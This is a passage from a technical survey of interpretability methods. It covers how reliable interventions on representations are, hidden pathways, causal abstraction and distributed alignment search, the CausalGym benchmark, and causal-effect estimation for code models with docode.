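| RLACE | Linear, erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

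FGSM follows a probe's gradient for one step, PGD takes many smaller steps, and AutoAttack combines several such attacks. RLACE looks for a small set of directions whose removal most hinders a linear classifier. The comparison does not include nonlinear erasure.

Making an intervention stronger generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity, and no method did well on both. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, had warned that more powerful interventions may cause more collateral damage. The nonlinear methods' low selectivity is consistent with that warning. Canby and colleagues suggest that these methods may have learned spurious associations from their training data. AlterRep may have done better partly because of the choice of layer, since representations may be more linear in the final layer. In tests on all layers, AlterRep beat the gradient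 methods in the later layers.

Stronger interventions also tended to change BERT's agreement accuracy more. But they alter both the target and other properties more, and either could cause the larger change in accuracy. The size of that change is therefore not a good guide to an intervention's reliability.

The ranking also depends on the model. When Khorasani and colleagues applied the same scores to agreement, AlterRep was again well ahead in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where FGSM and PGD had reliabilities of only 0.42 and 0.47. In Pythia-70M, FGSM and PGD both scored 0.61 and AlterRep scored lower. FGSM's 0.61 combined a selectivity of almost 1 with a completeness of only 0.44. An intervention that often fails to change its target can therefore score higher than one that changes its target but also disturbs another property.

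### What the scores inherit from probes

Training the validation probes separately prevents an intervention from scoring well only because it works against the probe that guided it. But validation probes may still detect features that the model doesn't use. Lasri and colleagues found that a probe could predict a verb's number from directions that BERT hardly relied on. A validation probe that used such directions could make an intervention look complete when BERT's own encoding had barely changed. Scores also depend on the type of probe. INLP and RLACE had higher completeness and lower selectivity when the validation probes were linear.

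The scores for erasure are especially hard to interpret. A completeness of 0.33 means that, after INLP, the probe still gave the likelier number, singular or plural, an average probability of about 83%. The score does not show whether that answer was correct. About 70% of the subjects were singular. If a probe gave every erased vector a 70% chance of being singular, completeness would be only 0.6, even though the probe's answer no longer depended on the sentence. Canby and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect a probe never trained on erased vectors to fall back on this base rate, but there is no clear reason to expect it to give equal probabilities either.

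AlterRep's best result came at *α* = 0.1. This setting is so weak that the resulting vectors are close to those INLP would produce with the same classifiers, yet AlterRep's completeness is 1.00. Much of the gap between the two methods may therefore reflect how the probe responds to unusual vectors, rather than how much information about grammatical number remains.

Canby and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The subject of an English sentence can be "girl" or "girls", but it can't be a noun without grammatical number, so no natural sentence corresponds to an erased vector. They conclude that the idea of erasure is itself the problem. The low scores alone don't establish this. A more direct test would check whether the probe's answers still vary with the subject's true number after erasure.

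A selectivity score covers only the properties that researchers chose to measure. The BERT experiment measured a single property, which does not exist in the 83% of sentences that have no prepositional phrase before the verb. In most of the other tests by Khorasani and colleagues, the second property was the type of the latest preposition near the verb. All four methods had perfect selectivity in both models on one set of sentences with relative clauses, probably because these sentences rarely or never contain a preposition, so the probe had nothing to detect.

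### Vectors the model never produces

An intervention may also produce a vector that the model would not compute for any ordinary input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this can happen even when every number in the vector comes from a real input. Suppose a layer's normal vectors fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They also found shifts away from the normal vectors in three common kinds of intervention on real models.

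A shift is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect the later layers, but it is a problem if it activates a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. In their example, a network assigns an input to class A if the total output of three units is positive. The third unit outputs max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄), which is 0 for every vector that a normal input produces.

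To turn class B into class A, a researcher adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The class-B vector (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now outputs 0.5 and the others output 0, so the network answers A as intended, but through a unit that plays no part in normal decisions. A hidden pathway can also leave the answer unchanged in one context and alter it in another, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts.

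One control is to move the altered vector to the nearest point in the region spanned by normal class-A vectors. In the example, this silences the third unit and the network no longer answers A, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that the hidden pathway caused the effect. But the corrected vector, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the midpoint of the two normal class-A vectors, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the network does not classify it as class A. A network may therefore fail after such a correction only because the correction produced another unusual vector.

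Another control penalises altered vectors during training if they differ from normal vectors with the same property values. This reduced the shift in a 7-billion-parameter model without making the interventions less successful. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller shift does not rule out hidden pathways.

### Detecting the right answer from the wrong mechanism

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from normal vectors warns that an intervention has succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They added hidden pathways, which stayed inactive on all the test prompts, to four models ranging from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she". After each successful intervention, they switched the added pathways off. If that flipped the answer, the intervention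 had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen scored each warning measure by how often it ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. Distance to the nearest normal vector never scored above 0.62, and on the pronoun task it scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to normal vectors than the genuine ones. They suggest that a small change can be enough to alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

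Their alternative forces each neuron in the layers after the intervention back into the range it has on normal inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons left their normal range, the condition it is designed to detect. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Correcting the combination first raised most of these scores to between 0.73 and 0.85, but the result for pronouns in Qwen remained at chance.

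In models without added pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range, which suggests that this kind of failure is rare. In the models with added pathways, the same check caught 80% to 94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism and involved out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that involved only abnormal combinations of neuron values. The interventions were swaps between inputs, shifts along average differences and learned directions, so the result may not hold for erasure or AlterRep.

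Liu and Chen found one suspicious case in unmodified Qwen, when they trained an intervention to change the verb's number without using the directions that normally work best. The intervention rarely succeeded, but about 30% of its successes (49 of 154 in one setting) depended on out-of-range neurons. They treat these successes as candidates for closer inspection, because later layers may compensate when neurons are forced back into range, which would distort the estimate.

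## Swapping activations between inputs, and causal abstraction

An interchange intervention replaces an activation computed on one input with the activation computed on another. The researcher therefore does not have to decide in advance what a "plural" vector should look like.

### One swap, step by step

Suppose the base input is "The author near the senators" and the source input is "The authors near the senators". The researcher runs the model on the source and stores the vector at "authors" in one layer. The researcher then runs the model on the base, replaces the vector at "author" in that layer with the stored one, and checks whether "are" becomes more probable than "is". If nothing changes, the information that the subject is plural may already have moved to another word's vector.

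Many researchers call this swap activation patching. The change it causes in the output is the natural indirect effect from mediation analysis, with the swapped activation as the mediator.

Swapping activations between "author" and "teachers" would transfer the profession as well as the number. To argue that the model has a separate variable for number, a researcher needs a hypothesis that predicts the result of every swap, including swaps between sentences that differ in other ways.

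### A simple model of a complicated one

In causal abstraction, such a hypothesis takes the form of a second, high-level causal model that is much simpler than the network. Suppose a network has to continue sentences such as "Today the key" and "Yesterday the keys" with "is", "are", "was" or "were". The high-level model could compute two variables, the subject's number and the tense, and then use them to look up the verb.

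Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define when such a model correctly describes a network. The definition requires an alignment, which assigns each high-level variable its own part of the network and a function that translates the activations there into the variable's values. One group of neurons might stand for number and another for tense. The high-level model *H* is then a constructive abstraction of the network *L* if

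*τ*(*L*_{I←i}(*x*)) = *H*_{τ(I←i)}(*τ*(*x*))

for every input *x* and every intervention that sets a part *I* of the network to the values *i*. Here *τ* translates from the network to the high-level model. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and intervening on the high-level model. If someone sets the number neurons to "plural" while the network reads "Today the key", the network must answer "are", and not "were" or "is".

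The alignment is an essential part of the claim. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between two models under corresponding interventions does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Networks rarely satisfy the definition exactly, so researchers measure interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps for which the network and the high-level model give the same output. In the invented example below, the researcher swaps the activations of the neurons aligned with one variable at a time.

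| Base | Source | Variable swapped | High-level model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today the key | Yesterday the keys | Number | are | are |
| Today the key | Yesterday the keys | Tense | was | was |
| Yesterday the keys | Today the key | Number | was | is |
| Today the keys | Yesterday the key | Tense | were | were |
| Today the keys | Today the key | Number | is | is |

Four of the five answers match, so IIA is 80%. In the third row, the swap changed the tense as well as the number, which suggests that the neurons aligned with number also carry some information about tense. The network could still choose the right verb for every ordinary sentence, because its accuracy on those does not depend on the alignment.

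The score also depends on the choice of pairs. If the base and source subjects are both singular or both plural, swapping the number neurons should leave the verb unchanged, but so would swapping neurons that have no effect on the verb. When singular and plural subjects are equally common and the researcher pairs sentences at random, half of the number swaps are of this kind, so even a useless alignment would score about 50% across all number swaps.

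There is also some disagreement about what an imperfect score means. If a network follows the agreement rule except after a few attractors, one could write a more complicated high-level model that reproduces those errors. On the account that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the network strictly implements the complicated model. They think the simpler model may still explain more, for instance because simple models tend to predict new cases better. Only the simpler model lets us describe the network as misrepresenting a singular subject as plural, since in the complicated one the wrong verb is the intended result.

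### Distributed alignment search

An alignment with groups of neurons can fail even though the high-level model is right, because a network may store its variables in directions that cut across neurons. Geiger, Wu and their co-authors illustrate this with a network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

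*h*₁ = 0.94 *x*₁ − 0.34 *x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34 *x*₁ + 0.94 *x*₂

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8. This is always correct, since the sum is 1.88 for (1, 1) and at most 1.28 for any other input. If a researcher aligns the first input with *h*₁ and swaps *h*₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1), both inputs should then count as 1. But *h*₁ is 0.60 in the source and *h*₂ is 0.94 in the base, so the sum is 1.54 and the network outputs "false".

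Rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates that equal the two inputs. If the researcher swaps the first coordinate and then undoes the rotation, the hidden vector becomes (0.60, 1.28), and the network answers "true". The error was therefore in the choice of neurons, not in the high-level model.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation from examples:

1. Run the network on the base and the source, and take the vector of each at the chosen layer.
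2. Multiply both vectors by a rotation matrix **R**.
3. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Undo the rotation and let the network finish.
5. Adjust **R** by gradient descent to make the high-level model's answer for this swap more probable.

The network's parameters stay fixed. The unswapped coordinates keep their base values, and Grant and colleagues note that the framework reserves one subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour. The researcher still has to choose *k*, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version, Boundless DAS, that learns *k* with a mask instead of a manual search.

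If *k* is 1, the swap has a simple form. For a base vector **b**, a source vector **s** and a learned direction **a** of length 1, the new vector is:

**b**′ = **b** + (**s** · **a** − **b** · **a**) **a**

If **b** = (3, 1), **s** = (−2, 5) and **a** = (1, 0), then **b**′ is (−2, 1). Like this swap, AlterRep changes a vector only along chosen directions, but the researcher sets the strength of the change instead of taking the new value from another sentence.

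Geiger and his co-authors first tested DAS on a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. The answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and "false" for (A, B, C, C). Their high-level model checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. In the network's first layer, DAS found alignments with an IIA of up to 1.00, while the best groups of neurons from a brute-force search reached 0.60. A rival model, which stores the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the last step, scored about 0.50. Both high-level models solve the task, so they could be distinguished only by swapping activations. These scores were measured on the training pairs, so they do not show whether the alignment holds for new ones.

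Their second experiment shows how a perfect score can mislead. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that aligned perfectly with a variable for whether the first word entails the second. They then searched inside this subspace with a second rotation and found that it split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words (an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98). BERT apparently still represented the two words separately at that layer, rather than the entailment relation between them. The same test on the equality network scored at most 0.51, so that network seemed to store the relation.

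### CausalGym

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared DAS with other ways of finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks in English. The tasks include subject-verb agreement, the choice between "he" and "she", words such as "any" that need a suitable context, and the link between a word such as "who" and the gap it fills. Templates generate pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in one feature and have different expected next words. Each task has 400 pairs for training and 100 for testing.

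They tested nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and seven methods. Four methods use labeled examples: DAS, a linear probe, the difference between the two class averages, and linear discriminant analysis. Principal component analysis and *k*-means clustering don't use labels, and a random direction serves as a baseline. Each method produces a direction **a** for the one-dimensional swap above.

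The measure is a log odds ratio. With *p* for the original model and *p*′ for the model after the swap, it is:

log [ (*p*(is) / *p*(are)) × (*p*′(are) / *p*′(is)) ]

If a swap shifts the odds from 9:1 for "is" to 9:1 for "are", the odds ratio is 81 and its natural logarithm is about 4.4. A swap with no effect scores 0. For each layer, Arora and colleagues took the largest average effect at any position in the sentence, then averaged these values over the layers.

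A method may have a strong effect only because it is good at forcing outputs. DAS is the only one of the seven methods that uses the model's outputs in training, so Arora and colleagues adapted the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang. They kept the sentences but replaced the correct words with arbitrary ones, such as "dog" for a masculine subject and "give" for a feminine one. Then they subtracted the effect on the control task from the effect on the real task. They call this difference selectivity, but it doesn't measure whether other properties stay unchanged, so the table lists it as the adjusted effect.

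| Pythia model | DAS | Probe | Class averages | DAS, adjusted | Probe, adjusted | Class averages, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

DAS had by far the largest effect at every model size. In the 1B model, its score corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 46,000, compared with about 39 for the probe. After the adjustment, the probe scored higher than DAS in models with at least 160 million parameters, and the difference between class averages also did from 1.4 billion. The methods that don't use labels did worse than these three, and linear discriminant analysis barely beat random directions.

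The adjustment puts DAS at a disadvantage, though. A probe learns only to separate the two classes of sentences, which are the same in both tasks. It therefore finds the same direction whether the model should output "he" or "dog", and could hardly do well on the control task. DAS learns a new direction for the control task. Its success there shows that it can find a way to produce arbitrary words, but not that the direction it found for "he" and "she" is equally arbitrary. The control is good evidence that a large effect from DAS is not enough by itself, but weaker evidence that a probe finds better directions.

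CausalGym tests whether a swap changes the intended feature. *RAVEL*, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, also requires other facts to stay the same. For example, a method might have to change the country in which a model places Paris without changing the continent. *RAVEL* therefore tests completeness and selectivity together, and measures both from the model's answers rather than with a probe.

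### How the mechanisms develop in training

Arora and colleagues also used swaps to follow two tasks through the training of Pythia 1B. One was choosing between "any" and "some" after "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" or "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed". In the finished model, information about the negation moves from the first word to "that" in the early layers, then to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones, where the model uses it to predict "any".

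At training step 1,000, only the first word and "landed" mattered. By step 2,000, "has" had become important in the middle layers, and by step 3,000, "that" had too. In the other task, where the gap is far from its "who", the main verb became part of the mechanism only after step 10,000. Arora and colleagues conclude that the model first learns to move information directly to the output position and later adds intermediate positions, in discrete stages. But the checkpoints were a thousand or more steps apart, so a gradual change could look sudden.

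Kumon and Yanaka saw steadier growth when they patched whole activations at six checkpoints of the same model. The effects for two constructions with gaps rose throughout training, and rose sooner in the lower layers. Embedded questions ("The man knows who the teacher liked") were close to their final scores by step 4,000, but pseudo-clefts ("Who the dancer is listening to is") were still below theirs at step 10,000. Frequency may explain the delay, since embedded questions are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts in one English corpus. The two studies are compatible if positions become part of the mechanism at different times and then grow in importance.

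### Do constructions with gaps share a mechanism?

Linguists group embedded questions, clefts ("It was the man that the boss scared") and several other constructions together because they all link a word or phrase to a later gap. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether language models also treat these constructions alike. According to Kumon and Yanaka, Boguraev's team trained DAS on all but one of the constructions and applied the learned direction to the one left out. If a direction learned from questions also controls how the model handles clefts, the model probably encodes the two in a similar way. Boguraev's team concluded that the constructions share structure.

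Kumon and Yanaka raise two problems. First, the swaps act on the vector that each layer passes on, and different attention heads could produce similar vectors. Their own patching addressed this by finding that the same three heads were involved in all seven constructions. Second, they doubt that the sentences in earlier tests were new enough, since some of the output words appeared in both training and testing.

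They therefore tested DAS on sentences with new vocabulary and a new template. DAS failed to generalise, while patching gave much the same results as before. DAS did better when they applied it to the outputs of individual heads. The comparison slightly favours patching, which cannot overfit because it replaces a whole activation without any training. But the failure means that a direction can control the output on one set of sentences without being the model's general encoding of a gap.

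### A pathway the model does not normally use

DAS is optimized only to change the output, so it may do so by a route the model does not normally use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Makelov and colleagues raised this objection in 2024 under the name "interpretability illusion". The illusion combines two directions. Activations along the first differ between the two kinds of input but do not influence later layers. The second could influence the output but is dormant, meaning activations along it stay at zero on ordinary inputs.

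Suppose singular subjects have the vector (1, 0) and plural ones (−1, 0). The first coordinate has no effect on later layers, but a negative second coordinate makes them favour "are". The second coordinate is normally never negative, because the model passes on whether the subject is singular or plural by another route. Suppose also that DAS chooses the direction **a** = (0.71, 0.71). With a plural source and a singular base, the source minus the base is (−2, 0), and the part of it along **a** is (−1, −1). Adding this to the singular vector gives (0, −1), so the model answers "are". The swap changes the verb through a hidden pathway of the kind Grant and colleagues describe, even though neither coordinate influenced the verb before the swap.

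Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention can involve a direction that later layers ignore and still be faithful. In the example, suppose the ordinary vectors were (1, 1) and (−1, −1) instead. The model would then really use the second number, and the natural direction for a swap would again be (0.71, 0.71), even though half of the change would go into the first number, which later layers ignore. An ignored part is not enough reason to reject an alignment. One has to check whether the part that affects the output differs between ordinary singular and plural sentences.

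Sutter, Yao and their co-authors show that the problem remains even if both directions are active on ordinary inputs. They invented a rule under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine ones take plural verbs, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English follows this rule, yet they trained an alignment for Pythia 1B in which swapping the subject's gender strongly influenced the verb's number. The alignment had linked a direction that separates men from women to another that controls the verb. They call the result a parasite feature.

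They allowed a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on two coordinates. A rotation alone had some effect but worked less well, possibly because it limits how far the swap can shift the number. If two subjects differ by *D* along the gender direction, and **a** lies at an angle *θ* between that direction and a perpendicular number direction, the swap shifts the number by *D* cos *θ* sin *θ*, which is at most *D*/2. A linear map can stretch the shift to any length. Sutter and his co-authors prove that parasite features must exist for linear maps when one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

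Their second case is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible, whereas nobody would propose the invented rule as an explanation. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might use a variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing that variable's value with its value from a sum without a carry should change the answer from 91 to 81, and they found an alignment that produced this kind of change. However, deleting the two directions involved reduced the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of directions left it at 99.12% on average. The directions could control the answer, but addition barely depended on them, unless other components made up for the loss.

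They also propose a test that does not require deletion, in which they moved vectors to points across the two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. For genuine number agreement, sentences with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and sentences with plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. For both parasite features, the two kinds of input separated along one diagonal while the output changed along the other. IIA cannot reveal this difference because it measures only whether the swap succeeded.

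### Matching almost any algorithm to any network

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map from activations to variables to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, one can align any algorithm with any network under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
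- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every possible output is reachable from some activation in every layer.
- The order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The reason is roughly that the activations in each layer identify the input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore work like a lookup table that identifies the base and the source from their activations and returns an activation that leads to the required answer. The map then does most of the computation, and the network only has to turn the final activation into a word.

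Their experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. In one task, a Pythia model should continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same order or the reverse. With a nonlinear map, IIA reached 100% in untrained models with random parameters. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model began to solve the task only around step 3,000. With linear maps, IIA followed the model's performance more closely.

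The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter, Minder and their co-authors trained and tested the nonlinear map on different names, it scored poorly in testing. They accept that the map in their proof is an extreme case of overfitting. These limits are the best available reply to the objection, but only a partial one, because the learned maps worked on new sentences when the names had been seen in training.

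### Restrictions that give the claim content

A researcher can limit the permitted maps before looking at the results. In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues accept that a claim about what a network implements always depends on such a limit. They find linear maps plausible because later parts of a network can easily read linearly encoded information, and they knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a pretrained large language model. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such a variable, so limiting the maps to linear ones is an assumption about the network that could be wrong. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps if there is reason to expect a linear encoding, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. They add that nobody has found a principled way to do this.

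Linear maps rule out the lookup table but still allow gender to control the verb in Pythia. An alignment therefore also needs tests on new words and sentence patterns, and a comparison with an untrained network of the same size. In the equality experiment, Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small random networks, but could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Arora and colleagues found an effect in Pythia 1B even before training. The threshold for an impressive score therefore depends on the network's size and has to be set from such a baseline.

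Finally, the hypothesis needs to be compared with alternatives. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) questions whether a network has only one correct interpretation, and Sutter and colleagues cite it for finding that many algorithms can align with the same network. A good score for "the verb agrees with the subject" is therefore weak evidence if "the verb agrees with the nearest noun" scores just as well. Sentences with attractors can distinguish the two hypotheses. When the base is "The author near the senators" and the source is "The authors near the senator", swapping the subject's number should produce "are", and swapping the nearest noun's number should produce "is".

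## Causal effects estimated from collections of code

Swapping activations requires access to a network's internal states. Researchers who study code models, which are language models trained on source code, have often used only the models' inputs and outputs. They gather programs that differ in some property, such as whether they contain a bug, and estimate how much that property affects the quality of a model's predictions.

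*Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) presents a method of this kind called docode, after the do-operator. Its motivating example is a model that predicts buggy code less accurately than fixed code. The bugs may cause the difference, or program length may, if longer programs both contain more bugs and are harder to predict. Docode aims to separate these explanations.

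### The four steps of docode

The researcher draws a causal graph linking a treatment *T* (such as buggy or fixed code), an outcome *Y* (a measure of prediction quality) and confounders *Z*. Palacio and colleagues take the confounders from standard software metrics, such as lines of code and the number of loops, variables or return statements. They justify the arrow from these metrics to bugs by noting that more code tends to have more bugs.

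To identify the estimand, a software library called doWhy checks whether the graph allows the researcher to calculate the effect from the available data. The usual result is the adjustment formula, with the software metrics as *Z*. In two scenarios, Palacio and colleagues also try an instrumental variable, which must influence the treatment and affect the outcome only through the treatment.

**Estimate the effect.** For a treatment with two values, docode uses the propensity score *P*(*t* | *z*), the probability of treatment *t* for a program with metrics *z*. Dividing by this score gives another form of the adjustment formula:

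*P*(*y* | do(*t*)) = Σ_z *P*(*t*, *y*, *z*) / *P*(*t* | *z*)

Suppose 80 of 100 long programs are buggy and 20 are fixed. Each buggy program then gets a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 and each fixed program a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5, so each group counts as 100 programs. Palacio and colleagues instead match each program with one from the other group that has a similar propensity score, and compare the two. For numerical treatments, such as the number of layers in a model, they fit a linear regression.

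**Try to refute the estimate.** The last step repeats the estimate under four changes:

- Add a random variable as another confounder. The estimate should stay the same.
- Simulate a hidden confounder that correlates with both treatment and outcome. The estimate should not change much.
- Replace the treatment with a random placebo. The estimate should fall to zero.
- Use a random subset of the data. The estimate should stay the same.

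These tests can expose an unstable estimate, but they can't reveal a real confounder the researcher left out. Palacio and colleagues also check whether the data fit each of their seven graphs, and they accept all seven. This check provides no evidence for the basic graph, because that graph has no missing arrow and so no data could contradict it.

### Seven scenarios and ten models

| Scenario | What differs | Data |
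|---|---|---|
| A | Buggy or fixed code | 64,722 Java methods |
| B | Code with or without comments | 6,664 Java methods |
| C | Near-duplicates with small differences | 666 Java methods |
| D | Near-duplicates with larger differences | 8,097 Java methods |
| E | Number of layers in the model | Java methods from CodeSearchNet |
| F | Number of units per layer | Java methods from CodeSearchNet |
| G | Masked syntax nodes or masked random tokens | 8,299 Python methods |

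A method here is a function in a program. Palacio and colleagues trained nine of the ten models themselves on the Java part of CodeSearchNet, a collection of code from GitHub. Six of these are recurrent networks, and three are versions of GPT-2 with 6, 12 or 24 layers. The tenth is a ready-made BERT-type code model, used only in scenario G. All ten are much smaller than the code models of 2026.

The main outcome is cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives the actual tokens higher probabilities. Writing *Q* for the model's probability, the cross-entropy of a method is:

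−Σₜ log *Q*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁ … *w*ₜ₋₁)

The second outcome is the probability of each actual next token. Because single tokens are hard to interpret, Palacio and colleagues group them into ten categories for Java, including loops, conditionals, operators and blocks (brackets, semicolons and similar symbols). In GPT-2, block tokens had the highest median score on this measure and operators the lowest, but even the block median was only 0.09 after normalisation. Block tokens are also the most common category in all four Java test collections, which may partly explain their higher score.

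The published associations for individual token categories are unusable because the text and the tables disagree. For all five of these distances that the text quotes, the table gives one minus that value. For the effect of comments on operators in GPT-2, for example, the text gives a distance of 0.998 and the table gives 0.002, so a reader can't tell whether comments have a very strong association with the prediction of operators or almost none. The figures for whole methods do not have this problem.

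### Buggy code: a large distance and a tiny effect

Palacio and colleagues measure association in the program-repair scenario with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the distributions of cross-entropy for buggy and fixed code. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

| | Recurrent network | Gated recurrent network | GPT-2, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
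| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Estimated ATE | −0.0003 | −0.00002 | −0.0002 |
| With a random confounder | −0.0003 | −0.00002 | −0.0002 |
| With a simulated hidden confounder | −0.0003 | 0.00002 | −0.0001 |
| With a placebo treatment | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| On a random subset | −0.0003 | −0.00004 | −0.0002 |

For GPT-2, the association is 0.67 but the average treatment effect is only −0.0002. Palacio and colleagues conclude that the association is spurious and that bugs do not appear to affect the model's predictions. They propose the number of subwords, or tokens, in the code as a likely confounder. This number correlates with cross-entropy at about 0.87 in buggy code and 0.86 in fixed code.

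The two figures do not support this conclusion, because they measure different things on different scales. The ATE is a difference in average cross-entropy. The Jensen-Shannon distance has no units and responds to any difference between two distributions, including a difference in spread. Suppose every buggy method had a cross-entropy of 5, while half of the fixed methods had 4 and the other half had 6. The distance would be 1 and the ATE would be 0, even with no confounder.

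Resampling can also inflate the distance. Palacio and colleagues illustrate the measure by comparing bootstrapped cross-entropies. Bootstrapping usually means drawing many random samples from the data and recording the average of each. These averages vary much less than the individual values. If two groups of 10,000 methods had normally distributed cross-entropies with a standard deviation of 1 and means 0.03 apart, the distance between the groups would be about 0.01, but the distance between their bootstrapped means would be about 0.87.

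Another problem with the subword explanation is that a confounder has to differ between the two groups, but the distributions of subword counts for buggy and fixed code are only 0.06 apart. If subword counts fully explained the association, the distance for cross-entropy could not exceed the distance for subword counts, since applying the same process to two distributions cannot push them further apart. If the cross-entropy distance of 0.67 compares distributions over individual methods, subword counts alone cannot account for it. If it compares distributions of bootstrapped averages, subword counts could account for it, but the association among individual methods may have been tiny.

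A proper test for confounding would compare the raw difference in average cross-entropy with the adjusted difference. If both were about −0.0002, there would be nothing for a confounder to explain. The scatter plot of cross-entropy against subwords suggests this is the case, since Palacio and colleagues describe the points for buggy and fixed code as equally distributed.

They call the estimates robust because the four refutation tests changed them little. But a broken procedure that always returned zero would also pass all four. Supporting a finding of no effect would require showing that the procedure can detect an effect of known size, for example by scrambling some tokens in half of the programs and checking whether the estimate rises.

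The tests were more useful in the scenario with comments. Adding a random confounder lowered the estimated effect for GPT-2 from 0.0026 to 0.0015, and the placebo had an effect of 0.0006. A random variable contains no information about the programs, so this change shows that the estimate is noisy. Palacio and colleagues therefore drew no causal conclusion about comments.

### When a bug fix changes the length of a program

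Even a correct adjustment for length may estimate the wrong effect. Suppose a method crashes when it receives an empty value, and a developer fixes it by adding a check. The check makes the method longer, so length is a mediator, as it was when negations made documents longer.

Suppose the added tokens raise the method's total cross-entropy by 6, while removing the bug makes the remaining code easier to predict and lowers the total by 2. The total effect of the fix is then +4, but the effect at a fixed length is −2. The total effect shows how a model's score changes when developers fix their code, while the fixed-length effect is better for judging whether bugs themselves make code harder to predict.

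*The Confounder Trap* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for ordinary text, between changing one property while holding the others constant and changing the text's label, which may alter other properties too. In the program-repair scenario, the label "fixed" covers the removal of the bug, any added code and anything else the developer changed at the same time, such as a variable name.

Part of the correlation between length and cross-entropy may also come from how cross-entropy is calculated. The formula adds a term for every token, so unless Palacio and colleagues divided by the number of tokens, longer methods will usually have higher cross-entropy. Averaging over tokens would remove this source of correlation without a causal graph.

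### What adjustment adds to paired programs

In the parallel collections of buggy and fixed code, each buggy method has a corresponding fixed version. Any property that differs between the two versions is part of the edit, so the length of the original method can't confound the comparison, just as document length could not when a researcher ran a classifier on each document with and without a negation.

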